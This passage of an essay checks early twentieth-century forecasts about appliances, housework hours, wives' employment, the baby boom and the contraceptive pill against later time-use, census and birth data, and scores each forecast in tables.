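The timing fits poorly with forecasts that appliances would reduce housework. Ramey (2010), in *Trends in Time Use in Twentieth Century America*, points out that most appliances spread before 1965, while most of the fall in women's hours of housework came afterwards. Half of the century's fall happened between 1965 and 1975. Her figures imply that the share of women with jobs rose from about 43% in 1965 to 67% in 2005. Even if women with jobs and women without them had each kept doing the same hours of housework, that rise would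 have lowered the average by about 6 hours a week, half of the fall since 1965.

Housewives' housework fell by about 7 hours a week from 1965 to 1975, after allowing for family size and schooling. Laundry and clothes care account for 3 of those hours, cooking and washing up for 2, and child care for none. Ramey doesn't claim to know the cause, but suggests that frozen dinners, dishwashers and polyester may have mattered more than washing machines and vacuum cleaners, or that the contraceptive pill and the women's movement may have been responsible.

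The American Time Use Survey, which the federal government has run since 2003, provides more recent figures. In 2024, 87% of women and 74% of men did some household work on an average day. Women who did any averaged 2.7 hours that day, and men 2.3. Averaged over all women and all men, that comes to about 16 hours a week for women and 12 for men. These figures leave out child care and shopping, so they are not comparable with the table above. By the survey's measure, women's hours have hardly changed since 2003, and men's have risen by two or three a week.

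### The dispute over Lebergott's figures

Many economists believed in a much larger fall in housework because the economic historian Stanley Lebergott estimated that housewives' hours fell by about 42 a week between 1900 and 1966. Ramey checked his sources and found two mistakes.

One of Lebergott's sources was the Pennsylvania survey by John Leeds, which reported 56 hours of work for the housewife and 102 for everyone working in the home, including hired help. Lebergott treated the second figure as the housewife's own hours. His other source was Gilman, who had allowed six hours a day for cooking and twelve for all housework. She made up these figures as a reasonable example for an argument and had not measured them.

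The 102 hours are relevant to how much labour of every kind a home needs. But Leeds's families were better off than average and had more household help, so they can't represent the country. A fall in the cook's hours also doesn't confirm a forecast that the housewife would be freed from housework.

Adamopoulou and colleagues still cite the larger fall in housework, writing that the average household spent 58 hours a week on meals, laundry and cleaning in 1900 and 18 in 1975. Their series appears to be derived from Lebergott's. The match with Ramey's 58 hours is a coincidence, because Ramey's figure also includes child care, shopping and managing the household, which took up between 7 and 12 hours of a housewife's week in the 1920s.

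### Where the saved time went

The machines did save time. In 1945–46 the federal agency that brought electricity to farms studied how twelve farm wives did their laundry. For one of them, washing 38 pounds of clothes by hand took about 4 hours and ironing them took 4.5. With an electric washer, dryer and iron, the two jobs together took 2 hours and 26 minutes. Frederick remembered spending almost an hour a day cleaning and filling seven oil lamps, a job that electric light eliminated.

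The diaries show what happened to the saving. Ramey compared housewives in households of about the same size, a little over four people.

| Housewives' hours a week | Farm, 1920s | Town, 1920s | National, 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 23.5 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| Cleaning and care of the house | 9.6 | 9.3 | 9.5 |
| Clothes | 11.3 | 11.5 | 6.9 |
| Looking after children and adults | 3.9 | 7.2 | 8.5 |
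| Shopping, managing, travel and other | 3.3 | 4.4 | 10.4 |
| Total | 51.7 | 52.4 | 51.8 |

Housewives in 1965 spent 11.5 fewer hours on food, cleaning and clothes combined than the farm wives, and about 8 fewer than the town wives. Other work took up nearly all of the difference.

Cowan, a historian of technology, was among the first to explain how this could happen. She read women's magazines from the years after the First World War, when electricity, gas stoves and bathrooms reached middle-class homes. Some steps in her argument are better supported than others.

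Housewives lost much of their help. In 1900 there were 99 paid servants for every 1,000 American households, and by 1920 there were 58. (Cowan gives these as rates per 1,000 people, but they fit the census only as rates per 1,000 households.) Unmarried daughters and aunts, who had also helped, found jobs in town. Cowan's later article in *Invention & Technology*, "Less Work For Mother?", describes how the washing machine put laundresses and commercial laundries out of business. Housewives now did the maid's sweeping themselves, with a vacuum cleaner. In 1918 General Electric advertised the vacuum cleaner as better than a maid because it would not quit, get drunk or ask for more money.

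The decline in servants can explain only part of why housewives' hours did not fall as appliances spread. Ramey estimates that servants' work fell from eight hours a week per household in 1900 to one in 1950, leaving seven hours for others to do. That matters a great deal for the wealthy families that had employed them. But in one large 1920s study, nine in ten rural households had no hired help, and the wives in the study worked about as long as housewives in 1965.

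Second, standards of cleanliness rose. Housewives began changing two sheets a week instead of one, and teenagers changed their underwear daily instead of weekly. Men gave up detachable collars, so the whole shirt had to be washed. In the 1945 test, washing three and a half times as many clothes would have used up all the time saved, and Invention & Technology estimates that by the 1980s the average housewife was washing about ten times as much, by weight, as her mother had. Time spent on laundry was 5.8 hours a week in 1925 and 6.2 in 1964.

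If laundry took as long as ever, time spent on clothes most likely fell because people did less sewing and mending. That would make factory-made clothing the cause, rather than the washing machine. This inference is rough because the figures come from different calculations.

Cowan admitted that she could not prove standards had risen, since few people record how often they change the bed. The economic historian Joel Mokyr later suggested that standards would have risen because families were learning about germs and nutrition while they were buying appliances, and so wanted cleaner houses and better meals. Daminger notes in *Housewives rescued from washing-day drudgery* that, as far as she knows, nobody has shown that one caused the other.

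Third, gas and central heating ended the chopping of wood and the carrying of coal and ashes, which men and boys often did rather than wives. The diaries give little evidence that this reduced men's or children's housework after 1920. Husbands in the 1920s did only two or three hours of housework a week, so there was little to cut, and their hours rose afterwards. Children's hours stayed about the same for seventy years.

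Fourth, the housewife took on new jobs. Cars let shops and doctors stop coming to the house, so she drove to them, and she drove the children too. Time spent on shopping, managing and travel rose from about 4 hours a week in the 1920s to more than 10 in 1965. This is the best-measured of the four steps. For town wives, the increase would have taken up three-quarters of the hours saved on food, cleaning and clothes, and added care of children and adults would have taken up nearly all the rest.

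Work at home can also increase without any new machine. Since the 1990s American parents have spent much more time on child care, with the largest increase among college graduates. Valerie Ramey and Garey Ramey link part of the increase to competition for places at good colleges. In Canada, where university admission is less competitive, they found no increase among college-educated parents over about twenty years.

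Economists shouldn't have been surprised that hours of housework stayed up. Ramey shows that in a standard model cheaper machines can raise hours, lower them or leave them unchanged. Suppose a family devotes the equivalent of 60 hours' pay to its home, made up of 50 hours of work and machines that cost 10 hours' pay, and the price of machines halves. The family's hours then depend on the elasticity of substitution, which is roughly the percentage rise in machines per hour of work when machines get 1% cheaper compared with wages. If it is 1, the family buys twice as many machines for the same money, still works 50 hours and has better meals and cleaner clothes. If it is above 1, the family works less. Ramey's rough estimate for the twentieth century is 0.8, at which this family would work about 51 hours.

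Housework did get physically lighter. Mrs Verett, one of the farm wives in the 1945 study, wore a pedometer and walked 3,181 feet to do a wash by hand and 332 with the electric equipment. Running water also spared people from carrying it from a pump. But a home economist who measured a student's effort found that cleaning a carpet with an early vacuum cleaner took more energy than sweeping it. Cowan cites studies that found the hardest part of laundry was lifting the wet clothes, which people still had to do with early washing machines.

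Cowan also tested the sociologists' account by comparing richer and poorer families. If appliances left wives with nothing to do, divorce and paid work among wives should have risen fastest in wealthier families, which got the appliances first. But between the wars both were more common among poorer families. This is a fair argument against the idea that idleness drove wives to divorce or take jobs, but income affects divorce and work in other ways, so it doesn't show that appliances had no effect on wives' jobs.

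### The scores

A quarter of women's housework hours is a reasonable reading of Edison's "large portion" of their energy. None of the forecasts gave a date, so the table compares each with the outcome twenty years later. By 1932 women's hours had fallen by about 5%. By 1975 they had fallen by 30%, but more women had jobs by then, and frozen food and new fabrics had arrived. The 1920 promise was a saving of 18.5 hours, but housewives' time had fallen by about 3 hours by 1940. By 1965 the saving on the tasks the article listed was larger, at just under half of the promised 16.25 hours for the town wives and about 70% for the farm wives.

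The prediction that households would have fewer servants held up well. The number of servants per 1,000 households fell from about 91 in 1910 to about 67 in 1930, although extending the trend from 1900 would have predicted most of that drop. It is not clear that machines caused the decline. Immigration fell, wages rose, and young women found other jobs, so families may have bought machines because they couldn't find servants.

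| Forecast | Checked in | Outcome score | Rival that did as well | Cause score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking moves out of the home (Gilman, 1903) | 1923 | Miss | No change | Untested |
| Housewives depend less on servants (Edison, 1912) | 1932 | Hit | Trend | Disputed |
| Housework stops being drudgery (Edison, 1912) | 1932 | Cannot be scored | None | Supported |
| Electricity frees a large part of women's energy (Edison, 1912) | 1932 | Miss | Both did better | Not supported |
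| The same | 1975 | Hit | Neither | Disputed |
| Appliances save a family of four 18.5 hours a week (Ladies' Home Journal, 1920) | 1940 | Miss | Both did better | Not supported |
| The same, counting only the tasks it listed | 1965 | Miss in towns, part hit on farms | No change, in towns | Disputed |

Where a forecast has two rows, the first is the one to count in a tally.

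## Household appliances, women's jobs and births

Full-time housewives' hours of housework hardly fell as appliances spread, but far fewer wives were full-time housewives. About 5% of American wives had a paid job in 1900, and about 50% did in 1980. *Engines of Liberation* (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, 2005) attributes more than half of that rise to better household technology. Another 2005 paper argues that this technology also helped cause the baby boom. Both papers appeared decades after the changes they explain.

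### Who saw it coming

Edison's 1912 forecast mentions neither jobs nor births in the passage that the Thomas A. Edison Papers reprint, although *Engines of Liberation* opens with it as if he had predicted the paper's result. A reader in 1912 could have taken his "broader" fields to mean charity work, study or the campaign for the vote. Others expected the benefit to stay within the home. In 1930 a writer in New Zealand's Star (Christchurch) thanked Edison and his fellow inventors for freeing women from drudgery, and suggested that their reward might be wives with more "charm".

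The German socialist August Bebel came closer. His *Woman and Socialism* first appeared in 1879, but its passages on electricity mention machines shown in Chicago, so they must come from an edition published after the 1893 world's fair. *Communist Kitchen* describes electric machines that peel potatoes, slice bread and grind coffee, so that a small staff can feed hundreds of people and the private kitchen can disappear. *Woman and Socialism* predicts that a woman will choose whatever occupation suits her and work under the same conditions as a man, while nurses, teachers and friends help with her children.

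This forecast about women's jobs relies little on home appliances. Bebel imagined machines in large shared kitchens and laundries, and he thought only socialism could give everyone access to them. Gilman also wanted professional cooks to replace the home kitchen so that wives could earn a living. According to *The origins of the Bolshevik vision*, the Bolsheviks expected paid workers in communal dining rooms and laundries to take over housework. Soviet women did take paid jobs in very large numbers, but families still did most of their cooking at home.

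Nobody seems to have forecast that appliances would raise the number of births. Ogburn's speculation about the tin can implied fewer births, and American births had already been falling for decades when he made it. The economists' work is therefore all explanation after the fact and is relevant only to the cause scores.

### How a washing machine could lead to a job

The model in *Engines of Liberation* describes married couples, who have 224 waking hours a week, 112 for each adult. The husband works 40 hours for pay. The wife does all the housework, which takes 58 hours a week without modern appliances and 18 with them, and she either takes a 40-hour job or takes none. The appliances save 40 hours, the same as a full-time job, so a couple with appliances and two jobs has as much free time, 126 hours, as a couple with no appliances and one job.

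In the model, a wife takes a job if the couple values her pay more than the free time they lose. The model uses logarithms, so an extra dollar or hour counts for less the more a couple already has. It gives a weight of 0.33 to things bought in shops and 0.47 to free time (the rest goes to home-made goods such as meals and clean clothes). In 1900 women earned about 48% of what men did, so a wife's job would raise the couple's income by about 48%, a gain of 0.33 × ln(1.48) = 0.13. Without machines, the job would cut their free time from 126 hours to 86, a loss of 0.47 × ln(126/86) = 0.18. The loss is larger than the gain, so she stays at home.

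The table repeats this calculation for the other cases. Its last column gives the long-run results of the full model, in which couples can save, decide every five years whether the wife works, and wait for appliances to get cheaper.

| | Gain from her pay | Loss of free time | Wives at work in the full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No machines, wife earns 48% of a man's pay (1900) | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0% |
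| No machines, wife earns 59% (1980) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 10% |
| Machines, wife earns 48% | 0.13 | 0.13 | 28% |
| Machines, wife earns 59% | 0.15 | 0.13 | 51% |

Appliances alone bring 28% of wives into work, and better relative pay alone brings 10%. The remaining 13 percentage points appear only when both change, because a woman with 58 hours of housework a week has little time to earn a better wage.

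The strongest evidence for the theory is that many more wives took paid jobs between 1940 and 1980, even though women's pay relative to men's hardly changed. In the model, higher pay for everyone can't explain this, because it makes a wife's job more rewarding but also makes her family need the money less, and the two effects cancel exactly. Something else must have changed, and appliances are a reasonable candidate.

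But the model shows only that appliances could have had this effect. Greenwood and colleagues chose its weights so that about half of wives would work in 1980, so matching that year's figure doesn't test the model. The 1900 figure is a better test. The model predicts that no wives worked then, which is close to the actual 5%.

The 58 and 18 hours are a bigger problem. They come from Lebergott, and Ramey showed that his estimate for 1900 rests on mistakes. In the diaries, housewives spent only about 8 to 12 fewer hours on food, cleaning and clothes in 1965 than in the 1920s. If machines saved 12 hours instead of 40, the loss of free time in the last row would be 0.16 instead of 0.13, and the wife would stay at home. This doesn't refute the theory, because with different weights she could still take a job, but the size of the effect depends heavily on a figure that is probably wrong.

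In a second version of the model, wives divide their time freely between housework, paid work and leisure, and cheaper household goods account for about half of the rise. This result needs an elasticity of substitution above 1, so that cheaper machines reduce housework. The paper uses about 1.5, but warns that the estimates behind this figure come from business cycles, not long-run changes. At Ramey's rough figure of 0.8, cheaper machines would reduce wives' paid work.

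The theory could still be right, because the diaries also show that women with jobs did half as much housework in 1965 as women without jobs. Appliances may have mattered most to wives who wanted a job and could now run a home in the evenings, while housewives used the same machines to wash more clothes. Average hours among housewives would not show the effect on wives who took jobs.

### Tests on census data

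Owning a clothes dryer may make a wife more likely to have a job, but a job also helps pay for a dryer. Coen-Pirani, León and Lugauer (2008), in *The Effect of Household Appliances on Female Labor Force Participation*, tried to separate these effects using the 1960 and 1970 censuses. They predicted whether a wife owned an appliance from how many single women in her state owned one. Single women's purchases should reflect local prices and shops, and a wife's own job can't affect them.

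The share of wives with jobs rose from 33% to 43% over the decade, according to the University of Notre Dame, and the share of households with washers, dryers and freezers rose from 11% to 28%. Coen-Pirani, León and Lugauer attribute about a third of the rise in wives' employment to appliances. Single women's employment did not rise, which makes a general increase in jobs for women a less likely explanation. But the method fails if something else, such as new suburbs or rising incomes, led single women to buy dryers and wives to look for work in the same states. In the abstract of their published paper (2010), they leave out the one-third figure and write only that appliances "contributed".

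One of the three economists, Steven Lugauer, told the university that it was "not clear that women spend less time in the home" because of better technology. That is odd, because appliances are supposed to help women take jobs by saving them time at home. He may mean that wives who took jobs did as many hours of housework but to a higher standard, or that freezers and dryers let them choose when to do it.

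The results were different in an earlier decade, the 1940s. Cardia (2008), in *Household Technology*, compared about 3,000 counties between 1940 and 1950, when the share of homes with a modern refrigerator rose from 44% to 80% and the share with a private bath or shower rose from 59% to 72%. Outside the South, women's employment rose more where plumbing spread faster, but refrigerators made no difference. In the South, refrigerators were associated with more employment. Running water was harder to replace, but Cardia argues that most families already had substitutes for refrigerators, such as iceboxes, daily milk deliveries and canned food, and that these worked less well in the South because it was hot and ice was harder to get.

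To separate cause from effect, she also used facts such as how urban a county was in 1930 and how many homes had radios in 1940 to predict which places would modernise. Those facts may be related to women's job prospects in other ways. Her findings on types of job also seem fragile. In her 2008 draft she found no extra professional jobs where refrigerators spread faster, but Buttet and Dolar (2015) report that in her 2010 version she found modern appliances helped women into professional work.

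In *Assessing the Engines of Liberation*, Cavalcanti and Tavares (2008) compared appliance prices across rich countries from 1975 to 1999. They estimate that cheaper appliances account for 10 to 15% of the rise in women's employment in the United Kingdom. In South Africa, the economist Taryn Dinkelman found that connecting rural homes to electricity raised women's employment. Many of those homes had cooked with wood, so electricity probably saved them more time than a second appliance saved a British family.

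Estimates based on observed behaviour are thus smaller than the model's, although they cover different decades and countries. They also leave plenty of room for the rival view that changes in social norms and in the kinds of jobs available brought women into work, which Ideas for India's *Fruits of liberation* presents alongside the appliance theory. Appliances could not help married women get jobs that employers refused to give them. In a 1931 survey that Cardia cites, 77% of American cities said they did not hire married women as teachers, and 63% dismissed teachers who married.

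### Why births could go either way

Appliances that save a mother's time can make children cheaper, but electricity can also bring better-paid jobs, which make children more expensive. Suppose a child takes 20 hours of its mother's time each week and she could earn $1 an hour, so the child costs her $20 a week in lost pay. If a washing machine and a gas stove cut the time to 16 hours, the cost falls to $16 and a larger family looks more affordable. But if the power lines that run the washing machine also bring a factory that pays $1.50 an hour, the child costs her $24 a week, and she may decide to have fewer children.

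Appliances also make it easier for families to provide other things at home, including good meals, clean rooms and evenings by the radio. Parents may choose more of those instead of another child, or spend the time they save on the children they already have. The diaries fit the last possibility, since housewives spent more time on care in 1965 than in the 1920s. Economic theory alone is therefore not enough to predict whether births will rise.

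### Did appliances cause the baby boom?

In 2005 Greenwood, Seshadri and Guillaume Vandenbroucke used the first of these effects to explain the baby boom. Births per 1,000 American women of childbearing age had fallen for at least a century, then rose by more than half between 1939 and 1957. In their model, rising wages caused the long fall, and rapid progress in household technology between 1940 and 1960 temporarily reversed it.

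The model holds household productivity constant from 1800 to 1940 and after 1960, and allows it to jump only between 1940 and 1960. Its productivity values were chosen to best fit the birth figures, not measured. Bailey and Collins (2009) tested the theory in four ways in *Did Improvements in Household Technology Cause the Baby Boom?*

Household technology was improving quickly long before 1940, yet births fell throughout that period. The share of homes with running water rose from 24% in 1890 to about 70% in 1940, and the share with electricity rose from 3% in 1900 to 79% in 1940. Refrigerators went from almost no homes to 44%. Domestic service also shrank by over 40% as a share of the workforce as the baby boom began, which should have made raising children more work for families that had kept a maid.

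Bailey and Collins collected census figures on stoves, refrigerators, washing machines and electricity for about 3,000 counties. Counties with more appliances generally had fewer infants per 1,000 women. This link shrank after they allowed for differences in schooling, race, farming, house values and women's employment, but more appliances never went with significantly more births. Even the estimate most favourable to the idea that appliances raised births implies that a 30-point rise in washing-machine ownership would add 2 infants per 1,000 women, or 6 at the upper end of the margin of error, compared with about 45 added during the baby boom. Births also rose less in counties where modern stoves or electricity spread faster.

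Yearly births depend partly on when women have children, so the researchers also looked at how many children women had over their lives. For women born between 1910 and 1931, they estimated the share of homes with electricity in each woman's birth state when she was aged 15 to 29. Women with more exposure to electricity had fewer children, even after allowing for race, schooling and lasting differences between states.

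The Old Order Amish, a Protestant group, keep public electricity out of their homes, so the theory predicts a small baby boom for them or none. Bailey and Collins used the 1980 and 1990 censuses to identify women who were probably Amish because they spoke Pennsylvania Dutch at home. Average family size rose by 0.75 children between the women born in the 1910s and those born in the late 1930s. Among those who also had no telephone, a sign of the stricter groups, it rose by 0.94 children by the cohort born in the early 1940s. Among other American women, it rose by about one child.

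Greenwood, Seshadri and Vandenbroucke (2015) replied in *Measurement Without Theory, Once Again*. Their main point is that richer families bought appliances first and also had fewer children. In a hypothetical example, every family in a rich county owns the machines and no family in a poor county does. Without machines, the rich families would have 2.0 children and the poor ones 2.6, and owning machines adds 0.2. The rich county ends up with 2.2 and the poor county with 2.6, so comparing them suggests that machines reduce births, even though in this example they raise them.

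To show that this could happen in their theory, they simulated 500 counties with 1,500 households each. The new technology cut the time needed to raise a child by 20%, and both users and non-users had more children as wages rose and the technology got cheaper. Yet a simple version of the county comparison, controlling for income, still gave a negative link in the simulated data.

This is a good answer to the claim that the negative correlation disproves the theory, but it is a weaker defence of the theory itself. One reason is that the economists chose the model's settings to match Bailey and Collins's estimates of that correlation as closely as possible. The match was closer for levels than for changes over time, where the simulated link was −0.05 against a target of −0.15. The simulated baby boom was small, with births rising by 9% in ten years, whereas actual births rose by 32% in the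 1940s and another 13% in the 1950s. The reply also doesn't explain why births kept falling during the forty years before 1940, while appliances and running water were spreading.

The reply's argument about the Amish is stronger than their popular image suggests. Even the strictest Amish groups use washing machines, and the Old Order now has indoor toilets, continuous hot water and refrigerators that run on gas or kerosene. In 1989 the sociologist Donald Kraybill wrote that many of these changes had come since 1940. If the Amish modernised too, they are a poor comparison group, and the theory would predict a somewhat smaller baby boom among them. But Kraybill's account doesn't show how much of the change came in time for the baby boom, and in 1963 another sociologist, John Hostetler, still listed electricity and central heating among the things that Amish communities almost universally refused.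 The Amish baby boom is also hard to explain by the Second World War, because Amish men did not fight in it.

### Electricity before the baby boom

Researchers studying the earlier fall in births have tried to measure the two opposing effects separately. Vidart (2024), in *Revisiting the Link Between Electrification and Fertility*, followed individual women through the censuses of 1910 to 1940 and compared counties that gained power plants during the 1910s with similar counties that gained them later. The share of American homes with electricity rose from 15% to 35% during the 1910s.

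To isolate the effect of jobs, she compared women who already had children in 1910 with women who did not. Many employers refused to hire married women, and a wife could hide her marriage from her boss more easily than a pregnancy. The mothers therefore had little to gain from the new jobs that electricity brought. The fall in later births due to electrification was 0.31 children per woman smaller among the mothers than among the childless women. The figures imply a fall of roughly 0.37 for the childless women and 0.06 for the mothers.

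To isolate the effect of appliances, Vidart compared places where household electricity was expensive with places where it was cheap. Births fell more where it was expensive, by 0.036 children for every extra $10 per megawatt-hour, which fits the idea that affordable appliances made children easier to raise. This pattern was absent in the rural South, where she suggests that other changes mattered more, including electric water pumps, which reduced child deaths.

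She then built both effects into a model of the whole country. The total fertility rate fell from 3.8 to 2.3 between 1900 and 1940, and in the model electrification accounts for 3.1% of that fall, or about 0.05 children per woman. The jobs effect alone would account for 4.3%, while the appliance effect alone would have raised births slightly. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions, and Vidart is cautious about applying them to the baby boom, but she concludes that electricity had a minor influence on births in the twentieth century.

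The balance between the two effects also differs from place to place. An older American study, which Vidart cites, linked electricity to fewer births in the South and more births elsewhere between 1930 and 1950. *Does Electrification Spur the Fertility Transition?*, a study of Indonesia, reports that electricity was linked to fewer births in Brazil between 1960 and 1990, and that the pattern in Côte d'Ivoire differed between towns and the countryside.

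### The scores

Bebel's forecast cannot be scored because it depended on a socialist society, which Germany did not have twenty years later. The closest published measure of Edison's "broader" fields is the share of wives with paid jobs, a generous reading since he never mentioned jobs. A "large portion" can again mean a quarter. About 10% of wives had jobs in 1910 and about 12% in 1930, but half did by 1980.

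The theory that appliances raised wives' employment is rated disputed because the evidence supports some contribution, but there is no agreement on how much. The theory that appliances helped cause the baby boom is also rated disputed, although the case against it is stronger. Only Bebel's row and Edison's row for 1932 should be counted in a tally.

| Forecast or explanation | Checked in | Outcome score | Rival that did as well | Cause score |
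|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under socialism, shared electric kitchens replace private ones and women work on the same terms as men (Bebel, 1890s) | 1910s | Cannot be scored | None | Untested |
| The energy that electricity frees goes into "broader" fields, read as paid work for wives (Edison, 1912) | 1932 | Miss | No change did better | Untested |
| The same | 1980 | Hit | Neither | Disputed |
| Appliances sent wives out to work (economists, 2005) | 1900–1980 | Not a forecast | None | Disputed |
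| Appliances helped cause the baby boom (economists, 2005) | 1940–1960 | Not a forecast | None | Disputed |

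## Contraception and births inside and outside marriage

Economists disagree about whether appliances raised or lowered births, but the direct effect of the contraceptive pill was never in doubt, because a woman who takes it every day very rarely becomes pregnant. Its supporters also forecast that it would halt population growth in poor countries and prevent pregnancies among unmarried women. Both forecasts depended on who would take the pill and how everyone else would respond.

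### The forecasts

In 1954 John Rock, the Harvard gynaecologist leading the research on the pill, predicted that it would do more than any earlier discovery for "the happiness and security of individual families". He also thought it would help mankind, because he considered "sexual energy" a greater threat to world peace than atomic energy. The US government approved the pill as a contraceptive in 1960. A few years later, a doctor told a medical conference in Bombay that the pill would solve India's hunger and poverty by levelling off its population. A Time cover story in April 1967 was more cautious, predicting that the pill would "go far toward eliminating hunger, want and ignorance" if it could "defuse the population explosion".

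Others expected the pill to end pregnancy among sexually active single women, whom Rock called "naughty little girls". George Akerlof and Janet Yellen recalled in a 1996 Brookings article that many observers had expected easier access to contraception and abortion to reduce births outside marriage.

There was some evidence for this. In New Haven, a doctor named Philip Sarrel set up classes for 90 girls who had left school because they were pregnant, and gave them the pill or an intrauterine device (IUD). Based on past experience, he could have expected 50 more pregnancies within a year and a half. Time reported one, in a girl who had deliberately skipped her pills. But Sarrel had found the girls, won their parents' permission and supplied the contraceptives himself, and nobody was going to do that for every unmarried woman in the country.

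### Population and hunger

Twenty years after the Bombay conference, India's population was growing faster than before the pill existed, at about 2.2% a year in the 1970s compared with about 2.0% in the 1950s. The total fertility rate had begun to fall, but slowly.

| Children per woman | 1957 | 1960 | 1970 | 1980 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.8 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 (2024) |
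| India (estimates) | 5.9 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 4.8 | 2.0 (2019–21) |

Hardly any women in poor countries took the pill. Time magazine reported about 5 million users outside the United States in 1967, less than 1% of the women of childbearing age there. Most women in poor countries had no clinic that could prescribe the pill and examine them afterwards. Family planners also preferred the IUD for these countries because it was cheap and women didn't have to remember to take a pill every day. India's government relied on IUDs and then on sterilisation, and in 1976–77 its officials sterilised about 8 million people, many of them under pressure.

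India's birth rate eventually fell to about a third of its 1960 level. In the national survey of 2019–21, 38% of married women had been sterilised and only 5% used the pill. The population was still growing by about 0.9% a year in 2023, partly because high birth rates in earlier decades had left the country with many young adults.

A contraceptive reduces births only if couples want fewer children than they would otherwise have. Suppose a couple would have six children without contraception. If they want six, free pills will change only the spacing, if anything. If they want three, the pill can prevent three births, but so might an IUD or, less reliably, condoms.

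Couples in some rich countries limited births without relying on the pill. Time reported in 1967 that France banned imports of contraceptives and that few West German women used the pill. French women were having about 2.7 children each and West German women about 2.5, similar to American women, who used the pill more than anyone. France and West Germany both had a great many abortions. In Japan, which legalised abortion in 1948, the fertility rate fell from 4.3 in 1949 to 2.0 in 1957, and the government didn't approve the pill as a contraceptive until 1999.

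Better access to contraception does reduce births, though. In 1977 a research centre in Matlab, a rural part of Bangladesh, began sending health workers to offer contraceptives to married women at home in about half of the area's villages. By 1996 births were about 15% lower in those villages than in the others, but they had fallen steeply in both groups.

The link from population to hunger is weak as well. Between 1960 and 1980 India's grain harvest grew by nearly 60%, about as fast as its population, thanks to new varieties of wheat and rice, irrigation and fertiliser. Slower population growth would have left more food for each person, but most estimates of the gain are modest. *Economic Benefits of Investing in Women’s Health* cites a simulation of Nigeria in which births follow the United Nations' low projection, about half a child per woman below its main one. Income per head is 5.6%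 higher after 20 years and 11.9% higher after 50. Other estimates are much larger, at 31 to 65% for Kenya, Nigeria and Senegal, but they assume that every woman who wants contraception gets it.

### What the pill did to American births

American births started falling after 1957, three years before women could buy the pill as a contraceptive. The fall then sped up, and the pill probably helped, but a rough calculation suggests it can't have been the only cause. Births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 fell by 31, from 118 in 1960 to 87 in 1967. Time's figures imply that about 146 of every 1,000 women were on the pill by then. To account for the whole fall, the pill would have had to prevent about 210 births a year per 1,000 users, but married women had only about 157 births per 1,000 in 1960. Women on the pill were younger than the average wife, so they had more births to prevent, but many had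 previously used condoms or a diaphragm, which already prevented some births.

Comparisons between places and over time give better evidence. According to *Fertility in Advanced Societies*, the economist Martha Bailey used differences between state laws on selling contraceptives to show that contraception lowered yearly birth rates. The review also cites research linking short-term swings in births in England and Wales in the 1970s and early 1980s to changes in pill use, as women worried about side effects.

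A lower yearly birth rate may mean only that women are having their children later. Ananat and Hungerman (2012), in *The Power of the Pill for the Next Generation*, found that young unmarried women had fewer births at first as the pill spread among them. In the long run the number of births hardly changed, because women who had delayed having children had them later.

The delay did change who the mothers were. The women who opted out of early motherhood were those with good prospects, so in the short run a larger share of babies was born into poor households and a larger share had a low birth weight. Later, a larger share of children had mothers with college degrees and a smaller share had divorced mothers. A forecast of only the number of children would have missed these changes.

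Affordability may have mattered more than legal access. IWPR's *The Economic Effects of Contraceptive Access* reports that changes in the law led more educated women to delay births rather than have fewer, but federally funded family planning programmes reduced the number of children in both the short and the long run. A month's supply of the pill cost $11 in 1960, so legal access did little for women who couldn't afford it. By 1967 the price had fallen to $2, and some clinics charged nothing.

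### The rise in births outside marriage

| United States | 1960 | 1980 | Peak | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Births to unmarried women, share of all births | 5% | 18% | 41.0% (2009) | 39.5% |
| Births per 1,000 unmarried women aged 15–44 | 22 | 29 | 51.8 (2007–08) | 35.5 |

A 1960 forecast of fewer births among teenagers would have been right. The rate for women aged 15 to 19 fell from about 89 per 1,000 in 1960 to about 53 in 1980, and the provisional rate for 2025 was 11.7 (Hamilton, Osterman and Gregory, 2026, *Births*). But the rate among unmarried teenagers rose from about 15 per 1,000 in 1960 to about 28 in 1980, and most unmarried mothers are now adults. The official count for 2024 is in *Births*, by Osterman, Hamilton and colleagues.

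The forecast was about pregnancies, which probably rose even faster than births. According to figures in Brookings, births and recorded abortions among unmarried women rose from a combined total of about 410,000 a year in the late 1960s to nearly 2 million in the early 1980s. The real increase was smaller, because the early total leaves out many illegal abortions.

The share of births outside marriage can rise even while unmarried women's birth rate falls, as happened in the early 1970s, because the share also depends on how many women are married and on their birth rate. According to Brookings, 44% of Black women aged 15 to 44 were unmarried in the late 1960s and had 91 births per 1,000, while the 56% who were married had 129 per 1,000. Among 1,000 women, that makes 0.44 × 91 = 40 births outside marriage and 0.56 × 129 = 72 inside it, so 36% of births were outside marriage.

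By the early 1980s the birth rate for unmarried Black women had fallen to 82 per 1,000, but the share of Black births outside marriage had risen to 58%, because 60% of Black women were unmarried and married women were having fewer children. The fall in marriage alone would have raised the share to about 51%. Among white women, the share rose from 5% to 12%, and the birth rate for unmarried women also rose, from 13 to 19 per 1,000. Explaining the rise in births outside marriage therefore requires explaining why fewer women married as well as why more unmarried women had babies.

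### How contraception could raise unwed births

Akerlof, Yellen and Katz (1996), in *An Analysis of Out-of-Wedlock Childbearing in the United States*, proposed the best-known explanation for the rise in births outside marriage. It starts with shotgun marriage, the custom that a man marries a woman if he gets her pregnant.

1. Before about 1970, the stigma of unwed motherhood was so strong that most women would have sex only if the man promised to marry them in the event of a pregnancy. Men made the promise because the next woman would have asked for it too.
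2. The pill and legal abortion gave many women another way to avoid unwed motherhood, so they stopped asking.
3. Men could now find partners who didn't ask, so a woman who still did risked losing her boyfriend.
4. Women who wanted a child, objected to abortion or used contraception unreliably felt they had to stop asking too. Some became pregnant, and the father hadn't promised anything.
5. Men came to see the birth as the woman's choice, and so felt less duty to marry her. As more unmarried women had babies, the stigma faded, and so did the pressure on the next couple.

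An example with invented numbers shows why the custom could end for everyone. Suppose a relationship is worth 10 to a man, and promising marriage lowers that value by 4, to 6. If he refuses, he loses his girlfriend and gets one more chance with a woman he meets at random. When only 20% of women would accept him without a promise, refusing is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, so he promises. When 80% would, refusing is worth 8, so he doesn't. Once the share passes 60%, refusing is worth more than promising, and women who still insist on a promise can't get one, even though nothing about them has changed.

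Akerlof and colleagues compare these women to the hand-loom weavers, who lost their livelihoods to a machine they didn't use.

Births outside marriage can then rise even if contraception works as its supporters hoped. In this invented example, 1,000 unmarried couples have sex in both periods.

| | Before | After |
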